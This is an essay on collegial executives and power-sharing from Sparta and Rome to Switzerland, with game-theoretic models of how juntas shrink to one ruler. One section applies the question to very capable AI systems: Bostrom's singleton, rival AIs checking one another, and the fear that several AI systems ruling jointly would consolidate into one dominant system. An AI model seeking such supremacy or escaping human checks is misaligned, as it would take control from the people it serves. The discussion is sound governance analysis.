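# Collegial executives and power-sharing in history, and whether shared rule tends to become single rule

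## What collegial executives are and what consolidation means

A collegial executive is a supreme executive authority held jointly by two or more people, none of whom can lawfully command the others. Examples include the two consuls of the Roman Republic, the five-man Directory in France from 1795 to 1799, and the seven-member Federal Council that Switzerland has had since 1848. Most states put one person at the top. People have long debated whether shared rule can last or whether one ruler eventually takes all the power. Those who think about how to arrange the powers of very capable AI systems have recently returned to this question.

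Power-sharing, a wider term than collegial executive, covers any arrangement, written or informal, that guarantees several people or groups a part in the highest decisions. Every collegial executive is a form of power-sharing, but so is a coalition government under a strong prime minister, even though its members are not equals.

### Neighbouring arrangements

The cabinet under a prime minister is the hardest case to classify. The political scientist Arend Lijphart (2012), in *Executive-Legislative Relations*, calls parliamentary cabinets collegial because the cabinet as a whole has to make the most important decisions, whereas a president can decide against the advice of every minister. That definition is too broad for a study of who can command whom. Rudy Andeweg (2024), in *Political executives*, lists the powers that a prime minister may hold over other ministers: hiring, firing and reshuffling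 them, defining their portfolios, setting the agenda, and giving them instructions. In most parliamentary systems, the prime minister's vote in cabinet formally counts no more than any other minister's except to break a tie, but a minister whom the prime minister can fire is still a subordinate.

The border is blurred, though. A prime minister who depends on coalition partners often cannot use these powers alone, and in many Dutch and Belgian governments, Andeweg notes, the real leadership has moved to a small committee of party leaders. His example of a true "first among equals" is in Switzerland, where parliament picks one of the seven councillors each year to chair the meetings.

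Andeweg also separates collegiality from collective decision-making, which writers on the subject tend to conflate. Collegiality is the opposite of hierarchy, and collective decision-making is the opposite of fragmentation, where each minister decides alone within a department. Swiss councillors, for example, are equals who mostly run their own departments, while Swedish single-party cabinets decide together in meetings that the prime minister dominates. Consolidation concerns how hierarchical a group is, rather than whether its members decide together.

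Separation of powers between branches is different from a collegial executive. A president, a legislature and a court may check one another, but they do different jobs, and the executive job can still belong to one person. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber separately classified officials who could delay or veto the acts of the main authority, such as the Roman tribunes. A tribune could stop a consul but did not hold the consul's power. The "dual executive" that Carsten Anckar (2022) studies in *Presidents, Monarchs, and Prime Ministers* is also different. It pairs a head of state with a head of government, and the balance between them ranges from Sweden, where the head of state is purely ceremonial, to Peru and Sri Lanka, where the prime minister is clearly the president's subordinate.

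The last type is the council that only advises, whose members speak before the chief decides. Weber thought that a purely advisory body of specialists always tends to strengthen the chief, who gains expert information and can play opposed interests off against each other. Yet the Roman Senate, his own example, probably began as a mere adviser to the magistrates, and in time its advice bound them. It controlled the money, and its members came from the same class as the magistrates. A body's legal position is therefore a poor guide to its power, and this difficulty arises in every case of consolidation.

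### The main designs

The simplest collegial executive is two colleagues who can block each other. Weber took the Roman consuls as his model of officials with equal authority and no division of functions. He observed that when such officials disagree, they need to settle the matter by drawing lots, taking turns, consulting an oracle or turning to some controlling agency, and that in practice each tends to hold a veto over the other.

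A pact of three joins leaders who already have their own followers or armies, as Octavian, Antony and Lepidus did in 43 BC. A law may formalize the pact, but its power comes from the followers or armies each partner brings.

A directory is a committee that decides by majority vote, and members who lose a vote must accept the decision. Examples include the French Directory, the Swiss Federal Council, and the nine-member council that governed Uruguay from 1952 to 1967, which Lijphart describes as Swiss-inspired but popularly elected.

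A junta is a committee, usually of military officers, that rules without elections. Its members often command separate military services, which gives each of them some armed force of their own.

A presidency shared between communities reserves its seats for ethnic, religious or linguistic groups. Bosnia and Herzegovina's, for instance, has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member. Such a presidency is usually part of a consociational democracy, in which the main communities share the executive and have vetoes, autonomy and proportional shares of posts.

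The voting rule affects the size of the ruling coalition, the set of people who together hold enough power to decide for everyone else. Where each member has a veto, nobody can lawfully act against a colleague, but the college can deadlock. Under majority rule, the coalition can be smaller than the college. Three directors out of five can govern against the other two, and four out of seven against the other three.

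It also matters whether a college has an outside enforcer, a body other than the co-rulers that can remove or overrule any of them, such as an electorate, an assembly or a foreign guarantor. The enforcer need not have this power at all times. The Swiss parliament cannot dismiss a councillor during the four-year term, as Lijphart points out, but it elects the councillors and can decline to re-elect them. A junta typically answers to no such body, unless the officer corps behind it acts as one.

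### Five outcomes

A collegial executive can meet one of five fates.

| Outcome | What happens | Example | Consolidation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The college lasts | Several members go on sharing real control | Switzerland since 1848 | No |
| Sole rule in law | One member becomes the only ruler and the law acknowledges it | Napoleon Bonaparte, one of three consuls in 1799 and emperor in 1804 | Yes |
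| De facto single rule | One member controls the rest while the shared offices still formally exist | Stalin within the Soviet party leadership | Yes |
| Breakdown | The members fight one another, or the state splits | Yugoslavia's collective presidency in 1991 | No |
| Lawful replacement | A body entitled to do so abolishes the college | Uruguay's return to a single president in 1967 | No |

Consolidation occurs when real control passes from several co-rulers to one of them, whether or not the law changes. The result can be sole rule in law or de facto single rule. Breakdown doesn't count as consolidation because it scatters power and does not leave one co-ruler in control.

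Lawful replacement is the outcome most easily confused with consolidation, because a college that voters abolish usually does give way to a single president. It belongs in a separate category because no member of the college seized power; voters transferred it and could reverse their decision. Counting every college that ended in a one-person executive would group Uruguay in 1967 with Bonaparte in 1804 and overstate the tendency of shared rule to collapse from within. But a college that voters abolish after fifteen years is not evidence of stability either, because nobody can know what would have happened to it in the next fifteen.

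Weber remarks that both Napoleons had a plebiscite confirm their rule only after they had seized power by force. If the voters or the assembly could not have refused, the case counts as sole rule in law, even if they voted in favor.

Some cases pass through more than one outcome. Antony and Octavian went to war, which is breakdown, and Octavian's victory then made him the only ruler, which is consolidation. Bonaparte was not a member of the Directory when he helped overthrow it in 1799. He then joined a new college of three consuls and rose above his colleagues there. Each step in such cases has to be classified separately, or a single event will be counted as two outcomes.

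De facto single rule is much harder to date and prove than any other outcome. Thomas Baylis's definition of collegial leadership, which Andeweg quotes, requires a small body that decides in common "with no single member dominating their initiation or determination". On that definition, a college stops being collegial as soon as one member dominates it. A legal definition has the advantage of letting an observer ask who really decides while the college still exists in law.

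Finland shows how far political practice can depart from a constitution, even though its president and prime minister were never a college of equals. The constitution was meant to divide power between the two. Anckar recounts that Urho Kekkonen won the presidency in 1978 with the support of nine parties and 81.7 percent of the popular vote, and became the completely dominant figure in Finnish politics without needing to abolish the office of prime minister. Anckar therefore measures the powers of heads of state by political practice rather than constitutional text.

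Such measures depend on somebody's judgement. The gradual form of the process is called personalisation, in which a leader gains discretion over appointments, force and policy at the expense of colleagues. Andeweg finds that the literature on balance supports a related claim, that heads of government in democracies have grown steadily stronger. But this support rests mostly on the impressions of country experts, and little research follows the same countries over time. Any date given for when a leader went from first among equals to master deserves the same caution.

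### The question about AI

A protective AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI system charged with guarding humanity against catastrophe. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It might be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that stays in the background and guarantees security. The last of these is the closest thing to a protective AI in the older literature. A singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger, in Bostrom's words, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". Unlike a bad state, a bad singleton has no rivals to lose ground to or neighbours to learn from,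 and it might last for ever. Bostrom adds that a singleton need not be monolithic. Several AI systems that ruled jointly under one binding arrangement could therefore already form a singleton in his sense, and the fear that they would end as one dominant system is a fear of consolidation inside it.

Several writers would rather have many AI systems than one. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes that governments use AI systems with distinct, explicit values to check and balance the AI systems of companies and of other branches of government. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reports two speakers' bolder claim that rival AIs would keep each other from dominating humanity. Koichi Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes a "multipolar" world in which treaties or other outside factors keep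 any one system from gaining a decisive advantage, but he does not rule out a singleton still emerging from it. Political history is relevant because people have shared supreme power for well over two thousand years, while nobody has yet observed a group of such AI systems doing so. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) already draws on political precedents, warning that over-centralisation creates brittle single points of failure and pointing to the separation of powers and federalism. Rule by several superintelligent authorities has been studied less than rule by one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) analyses a single superintelligent authority and grants that several systems checking each other would change the analysis, particularly on resilience and freedom from domination, and may deserve separate treatment.

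### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show what self-interested co-rulers would do under stated assumptions about their strength, their knowledge and their ability to make binding promises. A model's logic can be valid even if its assumptions fit no real rulers, so applying it to a given case requires checking which assumptions hold there.

Case histories include details that models leave out, such as who controlled the troops and what happened when a colleague died. But there are few of them, and the famous ones are famous partly because they ended dramatically. Historians who know how a case ended can also easily find early signs of it.

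Statistical studies compare many regimes, so their findings depend less on any single case. But most of them cover dictatorships, parties and peace agreements rather than colleges of legal equals, and they rely on coded judgements of how much power a leader held. Leaders also choose whether to share power, and they often share it because they are weak, which makes it hard to separate the effects of sharing from those of weakness.

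Experiments can vary one condition at a time, and some now use AI agents in place of people. But the stakes are small, the sessions are short, and the agents are far weaker than the protective AIs in the proposal. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* describes how AI agents can already split into copies and recombine the results. No consul or director could ever do this, and better experiments on people would not close that gap.

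## Formal models of when shared rule shrinks to one ruler

In his 1987 book *Autocracy*, the economist Gordon Tullock wrote, "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man." According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, he had noticed that the people who overthrow a government have usually been high officials in it. He reasoned that an ordinary citizen has little reason to risk his life in a revolt, since he will live under the new government whether or not he joins, while an official who joins can hope for a better post. A ruler therefore has most to fear from the people who already share his power.

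Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, cite Tullock's mechanism for how a junta shrinks to one ruler. One member starts to gather power, and he rules alone if he succeeds. If he fails, the others remove him, which leaves a smaller junta in which another member eventually tries.

The argument depends on members leaving and nobody joining, so it doesn't apply to a junta that promptly fills its vacancies. It also has no time scale. A five-man junta that lost one member to a failed plot every four years would take sixteen years to reach one man, and something else might well have ended it by then. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the men who remove a plotter don't consider what will happen to them afterwards. Acemoglu and fellow economists built a model in which the men do consider this, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

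### Why three can hold together when two cannot

In the model, each member *i* of a junta has a fixed amount of power, γᵢ, which one can think of as guns. Everyone knows everyone else's power. In each round, members take turns proposing a new ruling coalition, and the current coalition's members vote on each proposal, with votes weighted by power. A proposal passes if its supporters hold more than half of the current coalition's power. Expelled members have no say in later rounds, and nobody can make a binding promise about future votes.

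A member's payoff in each round is his own power divided by the coalition's total power, or γᵢ/γ_X for a coalition X. An expelled member gets nothing. Those who remain gain whenever a colleague is expelled, so each member always has a motive to purge others. The model also deducts a small amount from payoffs each time the coalition changes, and it assumes that no two groups have the same total power, which rules out ties.

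If two members have powers 3 and 4, the stronger holds 4/7 of the total. He can vote the other out, and does, because this raises his share to the whole. The same happens in any pair with unequal powers, and the assumption about ties excludes equal powers. The result does not apply to real colleges in which two colleagues have equal force or respect each other's veto, because neither can expel the other.

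With a third member of power 5, the group consists of Three, Four and Five, each named for his power. Their total is 12 and none of them holds more than half, so nobody can act alone. Any two can expel the third, and both would gain at first. If Three and Four expel Five, Three's share rises from 3/12 to 3/7 and Four's from 4/12 to 4/7. But Four would then expel Three in the next round. Three foresees this and votes against the plot. For the same reason, Three refuses to join Five against Four, and Four refuses to join Five against Three. Every possible pair has a weaker member who expects to be expelled next, so the three stay together indefinitely.

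The same reasoning applies to any three rulers when none has more power than the other two combined. If their powers are 3, 4 and 8, however, the strongest can dismiss both colleagues at once, and their foresight does not help them.

To stay loyal, Three needs patience as well as foresight. Suppose that he values each round at a fraction δ of the round before. Loyalty brings him 1/4 in every round, worth (1/4)/(1 − δ) in total, while joining Four against Five brings him 3/7 once and then nothing. Leaving out the small cost of change, loyalty is better if δ is greater than 5/12. This is a modest requirement if the second purge follows quickly, so the prospect that the survivors would soon turn on each other protects the trio. But if Three expected to enjoy his larger share for years before Four turned on him, he might join the purge. For someone who values next year at nine tenths of this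 year, a delay of about nine years is enough to make betrayal the better choice.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove results for the two extreme cases. If members care enough about the future, the coalition changes at most once, in the first round, and the survivors then rule together permanently. If members care almost only about the present, the junta ends with one ruler, as Tullock expected. In the example, Three and Four expel Five, who started with the most guns, and Four then expels Three.

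### Which members survive

In general, a ruling coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. A subgroup is able if it holds more than half of the coalition's power. It is willing only if it would itself be self-enforcing afterwards, because otherwise some of its members would be voting for their own later removal. One person alone is always self-enforcing and a pair never is, so whether a larger coalition is self-enforcing can be worked out from the smaller ones within it. If several self-enforcing subgroups could take over, the one with the least total power does so, because each of its members gets a larger share there than in a more powerful one.

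Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) argue in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* that a coalition is stable when the smaller coalitions that could overthrow it are unstable. They infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

The rule can lead to the expulsion of the strongest member. Suppose there is a fourth member with power 7.5. Three, Four and Five have a combined power of 12, enough to expel him, and they already know that the three of them can hold together afterwards, so they do. The 2008 paper mistakenly adds that no winning coalition containing the strongest member would be stable. Three, Five and the strongest member would form a stable trio, because 3 + 5 is more than 7.5. The strongest member is still expelled, because that trio has a combined power of 15.5, and Three and Five do better in the one with 12.

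More power does not save the strongest member unless he gains a great deal of it. If he raised his power from 7.5 to 11.5, the other three would still outweigh him. If he cut it to 4.5, the lightest stable trio would be 3, 4 and 4.5, and Five would be removed instead. Tullock had expected members of a junta to arm themselves for the coming struggle, but here a member secures his place by disarming. Acemoglu and colleagues say that this is not a general rule. In the same example, the strongest member would have ruled alone if his power had exceeded 12. He is safe if he is weak enough for others to want him in their coalition or strong enough to rule without one, but he is in danger in between.

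In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research on autocracies, Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe a similar preference among rich oligarchs. Oligarchs may choose a weak leader because they fear that a strong one would take their property, even if they would benefit from a leader who could stop them from preying on one another.

### The effect of adding or losing a member

If power is nearly equal, the rule depends only on how many members there are. Applying it step by step gives the following results.

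| Members at the start | Members who remain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nobody is left to object |
| 2 | 1 | The slightly stronger member expels the other |
| 3 | 3 | Any pair would break up in turn |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | Some stable trio outweighs the rest |
| 7 | 7 | No trio outweighs the other four, and groups of four, five or six would break up |
| 8 to 14 | 7 | Some stable group of seven outweighs the rest |
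| 15 | 15 | No group of seven outweighs the other eight |

The stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A stable group of *m* members can take over any junta of up to 2*m* members, so the next stable size is 2*m* + 1.

This makes shared rule fragile in a way that Tullock did not describe. If one member of a trio dies, the stronger survivor removes the other. If one of seven dies, three of the remaining six expel the other three, leaving three of the original seven. A newcomer can also break up a stable group. If a man with power 3.5 joins Three, Four and Five, the stable trio with the least total power becomes 3, 3.5 and 4, and Five loses his seat to a much weaker recruit.

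These numbers are most useful for showing why replacement matters. If a college fills an empty seat at once with someone of similar power, it returns to a stable size before anyone can exploit the gap, but if it has to bargain over the vacancy, it is exposed for as long as the bargaining lasts. Egorov and Sonin observe that few dictators have solved succession and that only a well-organised ruling party does. Their examples are Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party from 1930 to 1994 and the Chinese Communist Party from 1976 to 2019, both of which rotated their top leaders regularly. The junta model includes no deaths or appointments, so it can show that a vacancy is dangerous but not how likely one is or how well a party would handle it.

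The table assumes that members can expel one another by force and that the expelled have no further say. Neither is true in Switzerland, so it would also be a mistake to explain the seven-member Swiss Federal Council by its size.

### Why a higher threshold can protect fewer people

In this model, making expulsion harder does not make everyone safer. Suppose that Three, Four and Five need more than two thirds of the power to expel someone, instead of more than half. This could represent a supermajority rule in a constitution, or an armed contest in which attackers need a clear margin over defenders.

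Four and Five together hold 9 of the 12 units, or 75 percent, which is enough to expel Three. Five then holds 5 of the remaining 9 units, or 56 percent, which is too little to expel Four under the higher threshold. Four can therefore safely join Five in expelling Three, and the two rule as a stable pair. Under simple majority all three were safe, because Five could have expelled Four once Three was gone, so Four had reason not to join against Three.

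A threshold of four fifths would make all three safe again, because no pair could reach it. Raising the threshold can therefore reduce the number of people it protects before increasing it. Nobody can tell whether a threshold is high enough without knowing how power is distributed. This makes designing a college difficult, because a threshold that seems cautious may protect only the members who need protection least.

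### When expelled members keep their votes

Acemoglu and colleagues then change one assumption so that members outside the ruling coalition keep their votes, as opposition members of a legislature do. A proposal now needs a majority of all members' combined power, not just that of the current rulers.

With powers 3, 4 and 5, Three and Four now form a coalition and remove Five from office. Four would like to drop Three next, but he holds only 4 of the 12 units of power. Three votes against him, and so does Five, who would gain nothing from the change and dislikes change itself. Three can therefore safely join Four against Five. Their coalition is the smallest one with a majority, as the political scientist William Riker predicted for legislatures in 1962.

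So the ruling coalition has at least as much total power without democratic institutions as with them, and in this example it also has more members. Acemoglu and colleagues advise caution about this result, because dictatorships usually draw their rulers from a much narrower group than an electorate. The comparison also counts only those in office. In the democratic version, Five is out of government but keeps his vote, which the others still have to take into account. In the junta he would have lost everything, and the result is the same whether the winners exile the losers or kill them.

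Like these retained votes, an outside enforcer such as an electorate or an assembly protects the weaker partner from the stronger one and so prevents the last step to single rule. It does not necessarily keep the original group together, and it may even make the first expulsion easier.

Real rivals have sometimes created such a body themselves. Egorov and Sonin trace many political institutions to the commitment problem, in which a ruler's promises are not believed because he cannot bind himself to keep them. They cite Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when control of the standing army passed from the crown to parliament, and Avner Greif's study of a medieval Italian city whose competing oligarchs delegated power to an arbitrator. In both cases the rivals moved force or judgement away from the person most likely to abuse it. The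 junta in the model has no such outside body. If Three and Four could bind themselves not to betray each other, they could safely expel Five, so the trio's stability depends on its members' inability to trust one another.

### A leader who takes power in small steps

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each junta member's power is fixed. But in many accounts of dictators, the leader began as first among equals and gradually gained power over the others. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, by the political scientist Milan Svolik (2009), models that process.

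One formal model has a leader and a ruling coalition of allies who share power with him. The leader can use his position to take more than his agreed share, for instance by putting his own people in key posts. He does this in small steps that the allies see only imperfectly. They may not know whether a new police chief was chosen for loyalty or ability. They can stop him only by threatening a coup, which may fail and get the plotters killed.

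The threat of a coup works best against large and obvious grabs for power. A small step is hardly worth a coup, especially if the allies can't be sure it was a grab for power. But each step they let pass makes the leader a little stronger and a later coup less likely to succeed. Eventually a coup is so unlikely to succeed that threatening one no longer deters him.

Svolik calls the regime before this point a contested dictatorship, or autocracy, and the regime after it an established one. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader, so he has to take their wishes into account. In an established autocracy, he has acquired so much power that they no longer can. The shared offices may survive in both, so an established autocracy can be single rule in practice even though power is still formally shared. The change from contested to established autocracy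 is the extreme case of personalisation.

In the model, not every leader becomes the sole ruler. Some overreach and provoke a coup, while others fall because their allies mistake an innocent move for a power grab. Leaders who survive the dangerous early years become safe, a claim researchers can test with data on how long dictators stay in office.

Svolik's model starts with a leader who already stands above the rest, so it does not explain how one of several true equals gains that position. For a collegial executive, that may be the harder part of the move to single rule. The model applies once someone controls appointments or the agenda.

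### How regular councils make those steps visible

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik argue that a dictator has reason to set up a council that limits him, because the secrecy of autocratic politics harms him as well as his allies. Allies who cannot see what he is doing may suspect him of cheating when he is not, and rebel.

In their model, a ruler controls a share λ of all the power in the country, and many local notables control the rest. To govern, a coalition needs a share κ, which is more than half. If κ is 60 percent and the ruler has 30 percent, he needs allies with another 30 percent. The notables together have 70 percent, so they could also govern without him.

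If the ruler's share grows to 45 percent, he still needs allies, but the notables hold only 55 percent and can no longer form a government without him. He can rule without allies only once he reaches 60 percent. Between 40 and 60 percent, his allies can lose their hold over him even though he still needs them, because no coalition can replace him. Boix and Svolik restrict their analysis to rulers below 40 percent, where a government without the ruler is still feasible.

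In the model, the ruler promises each ally a share of the benefits of office, but in a crisis there are none to share. If an ally receives nothing, there may be a crisis, or the ruler may have kept everything for himself. No court can settle the question, because the agreement between the ruler and his allies is the only source of authority in the country. The ally can only stay loyal or join a challenger.

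Whether an ally should join a revolt depends on what the other allies do. The revolt succeeds if at least a fraction ρ* of them join. If it succeeds, rebels receive the challenger's offer, θ, and loyal allies receive nothing. If it fails, rebels receive θ − *r*, where *r* is the punishment for joining, and loyal allies receive *b*. When everyone knows θ exactly, there is a wide range of offers for which an ally should rebel if enough others will and stay loyal if they won't, so either outcome is possible.

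Boix and Svolik remove this indeterminacy by assuming that each ally learns of the offer privately, with a small individual error, and rebels if it looks better than some cut-off. An ally whose information is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know whether the others have heard better or worse, and so treats every level of turnout as equally likely. To this ally, the chance that the revolt fails is therefore ρ*. Loyalty is then worth ρ*\**b* and rebellion θ − ρ*\**r*. Setting these equal gives the cut-off θ = ρ*(*b* + *r*).

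Suppose the revolt needs half the allies, and the promised benefit and the punishment are both 1. A challenger then has to offer at least 1 against a ruler who delivers the promised benefit, but only 0.5 against one who delivers nothing. A ruler who wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to keep his word.

A politburo, governing council or legislature that meets regularly reduces the secrecy, because its members learn more about how much there is to share and who is getting it. Everyone can also see when the leader breaks the rules, for example by making a decision without the council or no longer calling it to meet. The allies are therefore less likely to rebel against an honest leader in a bad year and more likely to notice a dishonest one. Boix and Svolik conclude that ruling coalitions with such institutions should last longer and cope better with economic downturns.

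But the council helps only while the allies could credibly rebel. Boix and Svolik expect leaders to abandon it once the balance shifts markedly in their favor, citing the Soviet Politburo as one example. A working council may therefore be as much a sign that power is still balanced as a cause of the balance. Their statistical test concerns legislatures and uses the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as proxies for shifts in power between rulers and allies. Both are related to the existence of legislatures in the direction they predicted, but both are fairly distant from what happens inside a ruling circle. The end of the Cold War also changed much else, including what foreign donors expected of dictators.

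A rival explanation, which Boix and Svolik associate with the economist Roger Myerson, among others, is that institutions such as councils help allies to coordinate. Each ally will resist a cheating ruler because each expects the others to. Boix and Svolik think that with stakes this high, the distribution of power and the rewards on offer matter much more than shared expectations. Their model supports this only if offers from challengers stay private. If council members could discuss a challenger openly, each would know what the others knew, and the outcome could again depend on what they expected of one another. If Myerson is right, a meeting at which everyone sees the leader break a rule could bring him down even after he has grown strong, whereas on Boix and Svolik's account the meeting would come too late.

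### Testing the assumptions

Egorov helped to build the junta model. He and Sonin warn in their survey against mistaking models with a handful of players for descriptions of actual dictatorships. These models are tools for studying organisation and institutions.

The most important assumption in the junta model is probably that removing a colleague leaves more for the members who remain. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their results extend to other preferences with this feature, but if members gained nothing from a smaller coalition, they would have no reason to purge anyone. Co-rulers who mainly care about policy, or who need each other's skills, are less exposed to such purges, though they may still fall out over policy.

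The model also simplifies force. The side with more power always wins, and an expelled member's power disappears with him. In a real struggle the weaker side sometimes wins, and the victors inherit the loser's soldiers. Inheriting soldiers can change which plotter refuses to move against Five. If Three were sure of taking over all of Five's forces, he would have 8 units against Four's 4 and would be eager to join the plot he rejected before, but Four would foresee this and refuse. If the two split Five's forces evenly, Four would remain stronger and Three would still refuse. The trio is stable in both cases, but only as long as the plotters expect the same division of Five's forces. If each believed he would end up stronger than the other, they would go ahead.

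Svolik's models treat information more realistically, since steps are partly hidden and coups can fail, but they treat the allies more crudely. Svolik and Boix assume that each notable is too small to matter alone. This simplifies the mathematics and, they say, does not drive the results. The assumption suits a party with thousands of officials better than a college of three, where one member's defection can decide the outcome. Allies in so small a group have good reason to fear each other as well as the leader, and the junta model is strongest in its treatment of that fear.

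Both approaches largely leave out people outside the ruling group. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) lists mass protests and revolutions alongside palace coups among the threats to non-democratic regimes. A shared outside enemy could hold rivals together even when the balance of power within the group favored a purge, or give one of them an excuse to take emergency powers.

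### Where the predictions conflict

The models disagree most about whether strength protects a member. Tullock and Svolik both expect a member who gathers power to end up safe if he survives the attempt. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, patient members expel another member because he is strong, and he would have done better to give up some of his guns. A record of whether the strongest or the weakest member fell first would help distinguish between these accounts.

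They also differ on timing. The junta model predicts at most one purge, at the start, and then peace until a member dies or a new one joins. Tullock expects a series of purges with no natural stopping point until one man remains. In Svolik's account, the allies' chances against the leader decline gradually, so the danger of a coup is greatest while he is new and fades as he becomes established. Rome's triumvirates are an obvious test of the junta model, which predicts that a balanced pact of three will last as long as all three live and their relative strength stays much the same.

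The two families of model can be joined through that last condition. If Five slowly recruits more troops, the trio is still stable when he has 6.9 units, because he cannot outweigh Three and Four together. At 7.1 he can, and he dismisses both. If he hides his recruiting well enough, a historian would see years of stability and then a sudden end to shared rule, with no earlier purge as a warning.

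If the others foresee Five's rise, shared rule still ends. Three had refused to join Four in a plot because he expected to be the next victim. Once he knows that Five will soon expel him anyway, he prefers one more round with a larger share. So Three and Four expel Five just before he reaches 7 units, and Four then expels Three. Five would promise to stop recruiting if the others could believe him. This case lies outside what Acemoglu and colleagues prove, but it follows from the same reasoning, and it suggests that their trio needs stable relative power even more than the right number of members.

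The effect of a council also depends on what its members already know. In the junta model, where everyone already knows everything, regular meetings would make no difference. In Boix and Svolik's model, meetings let the allies detect a leader's power grab early. When one member of a trio is gaining power, sharing information helps only if the other two can respond with something milder than expulsion, such as recruiting troops of their own or making him disband his. If they can only expel him, earlier warning only changes which member ends up ruling alone.

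## Case histories from Sparta and Rome

Sparta had two kings at a time for at least three centuries. According to tradition, Rome elected two consuls every year for almost five centuries before Augustus became its sole ruler. Neither case fits the junta model's prediction that two rulers soon become one. But a Spartan king or Roman consul who got rid of his colleague did not inherit the colleague's share of power, and other bodies controlled much of what the two might have fought over. The pacts between Roman commanders in the first century BC fit the model better, because the partners had armies and no higher authority could make them obey.

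### The two royal houses of Sparta

Sparta had two kings, one from the Agiad family and one from the Eurypontid family, who normally served for life. A king's death could start a dispute over which relative should succeed him, but the seat stayed in the family, so the surviving king had no vacancy to exploit. Five ephors, elected by the citizens for one year, supervised both kings.

Xenophon's *Constitution of the Lacedaimonians* describes a bargain that Sparta's kings and ephors renewed every month. The king swore to reign according to the established laws, and the ephors swore on the city's behalf to keep the kingship unshaken while he kept his oath. Everyone except the ephors stood up when a king appeared. When the king led the army in war, two ephors went with him. They watched how everyone behaved but interfered only at his request.

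At first both kings could lead the same army. In about 506 BC, Cleomenes I and Demaratus marched together against Athens. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), the Corinthian allies changed their minds just before the battle and went home, and Demaratus left too, although he had never before quarrelled with Cleomenes. The Spartans then made a law that only one king could accompany an army. This ended joint command in the field, where the kings had most power and a disagreement could do most harm.

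The two kings became enemies, and in about 491 BC Cleomenes had Demaratus deposed by reviving an old doubt about who Demaratus's father was. Herodotus says that Cleomenes also arranged a bribe at Delphi so that the oracle would confirm the doubt. He also says that Leotychides, another Eurypontid, then became king, so Cleomenes still shared the kingship, though with a friendlier colleague.

A king could also help try his colleague, though he could not convict him alone. The Greek travel writer Pausanias describes the trial of a king, also called Pausanias, in 403 BC. The judges were 28 elders, the five ephors and the other king, Agis. Fourteen elders and Agis voted to convict, and the remaining elders and all the ephors voted to acquit. But the ephors could also be harsh. Plutarch writes in his life of King Agesilaus (Perseids translation) that they fined him because he was winning the allegiance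 of too many citizens.

Aristotle thought the Spartan kingship lasted because it was divided between two kings from the start and because King Theopompus weakened it by introducing the ephors. In the part of his *Politics* reprinted as Ancient History Sourcebook's *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution, c. 340 BCE*, he adds that people regarded quarrels between the kings as a safeguard for the state. He also gives a reason unrelated to the number of kings. Each group wanted the system to continue because the kings had their honours, the nobles had the council of elders, and any citizen could become an ephor. In Crete, the equivalent officials came only from certain families, and ordinary people had no such stake.

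Aristotle complained that many of Sparta's ephors were poor and took bribes, and that their power was so great that the kings had to court them. This raises doubt about whether the two kings were a supreme executive. Herodotus writes that they could make war on any land they wished and that no Spartan could hinder them. Yet Thucydides reports that in 418 BC the Spartans assigned King Agis ten advisers and barred him from leading an army out of the city without their consent. By then the kings were closer to hereditary generals under supervision. Two men may find it easier to share an office when other people hold most of the power they would fight over.

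The evidence for this is thin. Lists of kings go back far beyond any reliable record, and most surviving accounts are by outsiders. Inventaire's library catalogue entry for *Polity of the Lacedaemonians* describes Xenophon's treatise as the only surviving contemporary account of the Spartan political system. According to *Sparta in Greek political thought*, Xenophon had fought for Agesilaus and wrote a work praising him. Xenophon also claims that Sparta's government was the only one that had never changed, which is hard to reconcile with the new law that followed the quarrel of 506 BC.

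### How Sparta came to have one ruler

Ambitious Spartans may have tried to change the system long before it fell. Aristotle mentions reports that Lysander, the admiral who defeated Athens in 405 BC, tried to abolish the kingship, and that a King Pausanias tried to abolish the ephors. The classicist Schieber points out that Aristotle's "King Pausanias" may refer to either the king of that name or an earlier regent.

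Cleomenes III, an Agiad king, made the decisive attack on the ephors in 227 BC. In 241 BC the ephors had executed a reforming king, Agis IV, who wanted to cancel debts and redistribute land. Cleomenes took up the same programme but moved against the ephors first. Plutarch reports that Cleomenes' men killed four of the five, and that he exiled eighty citizens and removed all the ephors' official chairs except one, which he kept for himself.

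Cleomenes kept the second throne but gave it to his brother Eucleidas, and Plutarch remarks that this was the only time Sparta had two kings from one house. Archidamus, the Eurypontid with the best claim, had returned from exile and been killed. Polybius blames Cleomenes for the killing, while Plutarch leaves open whether he consented to it. Sparta still had two kings, but because one owed his position to the other, this was in effect single rule.

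Antigonus Doson, the king of Macedon, defeated Cleomenes at Sellasia in 222 BC and restored the ephors, but he soon went home. In 219 BC the Spartans again chose two kings, a child named Agesipolis and a man named Lycurgus. Polybius says Lycurgus paid each ephor a talent of silver to be recognized as a descendant of Heracles. Lycurgus expelled Agesipolis a few years later, and nobody replaced him. Lycurgus was followed by Machanidas and then by Nabis, who ruled alone from 207 BC until his assassination in 192 BC.

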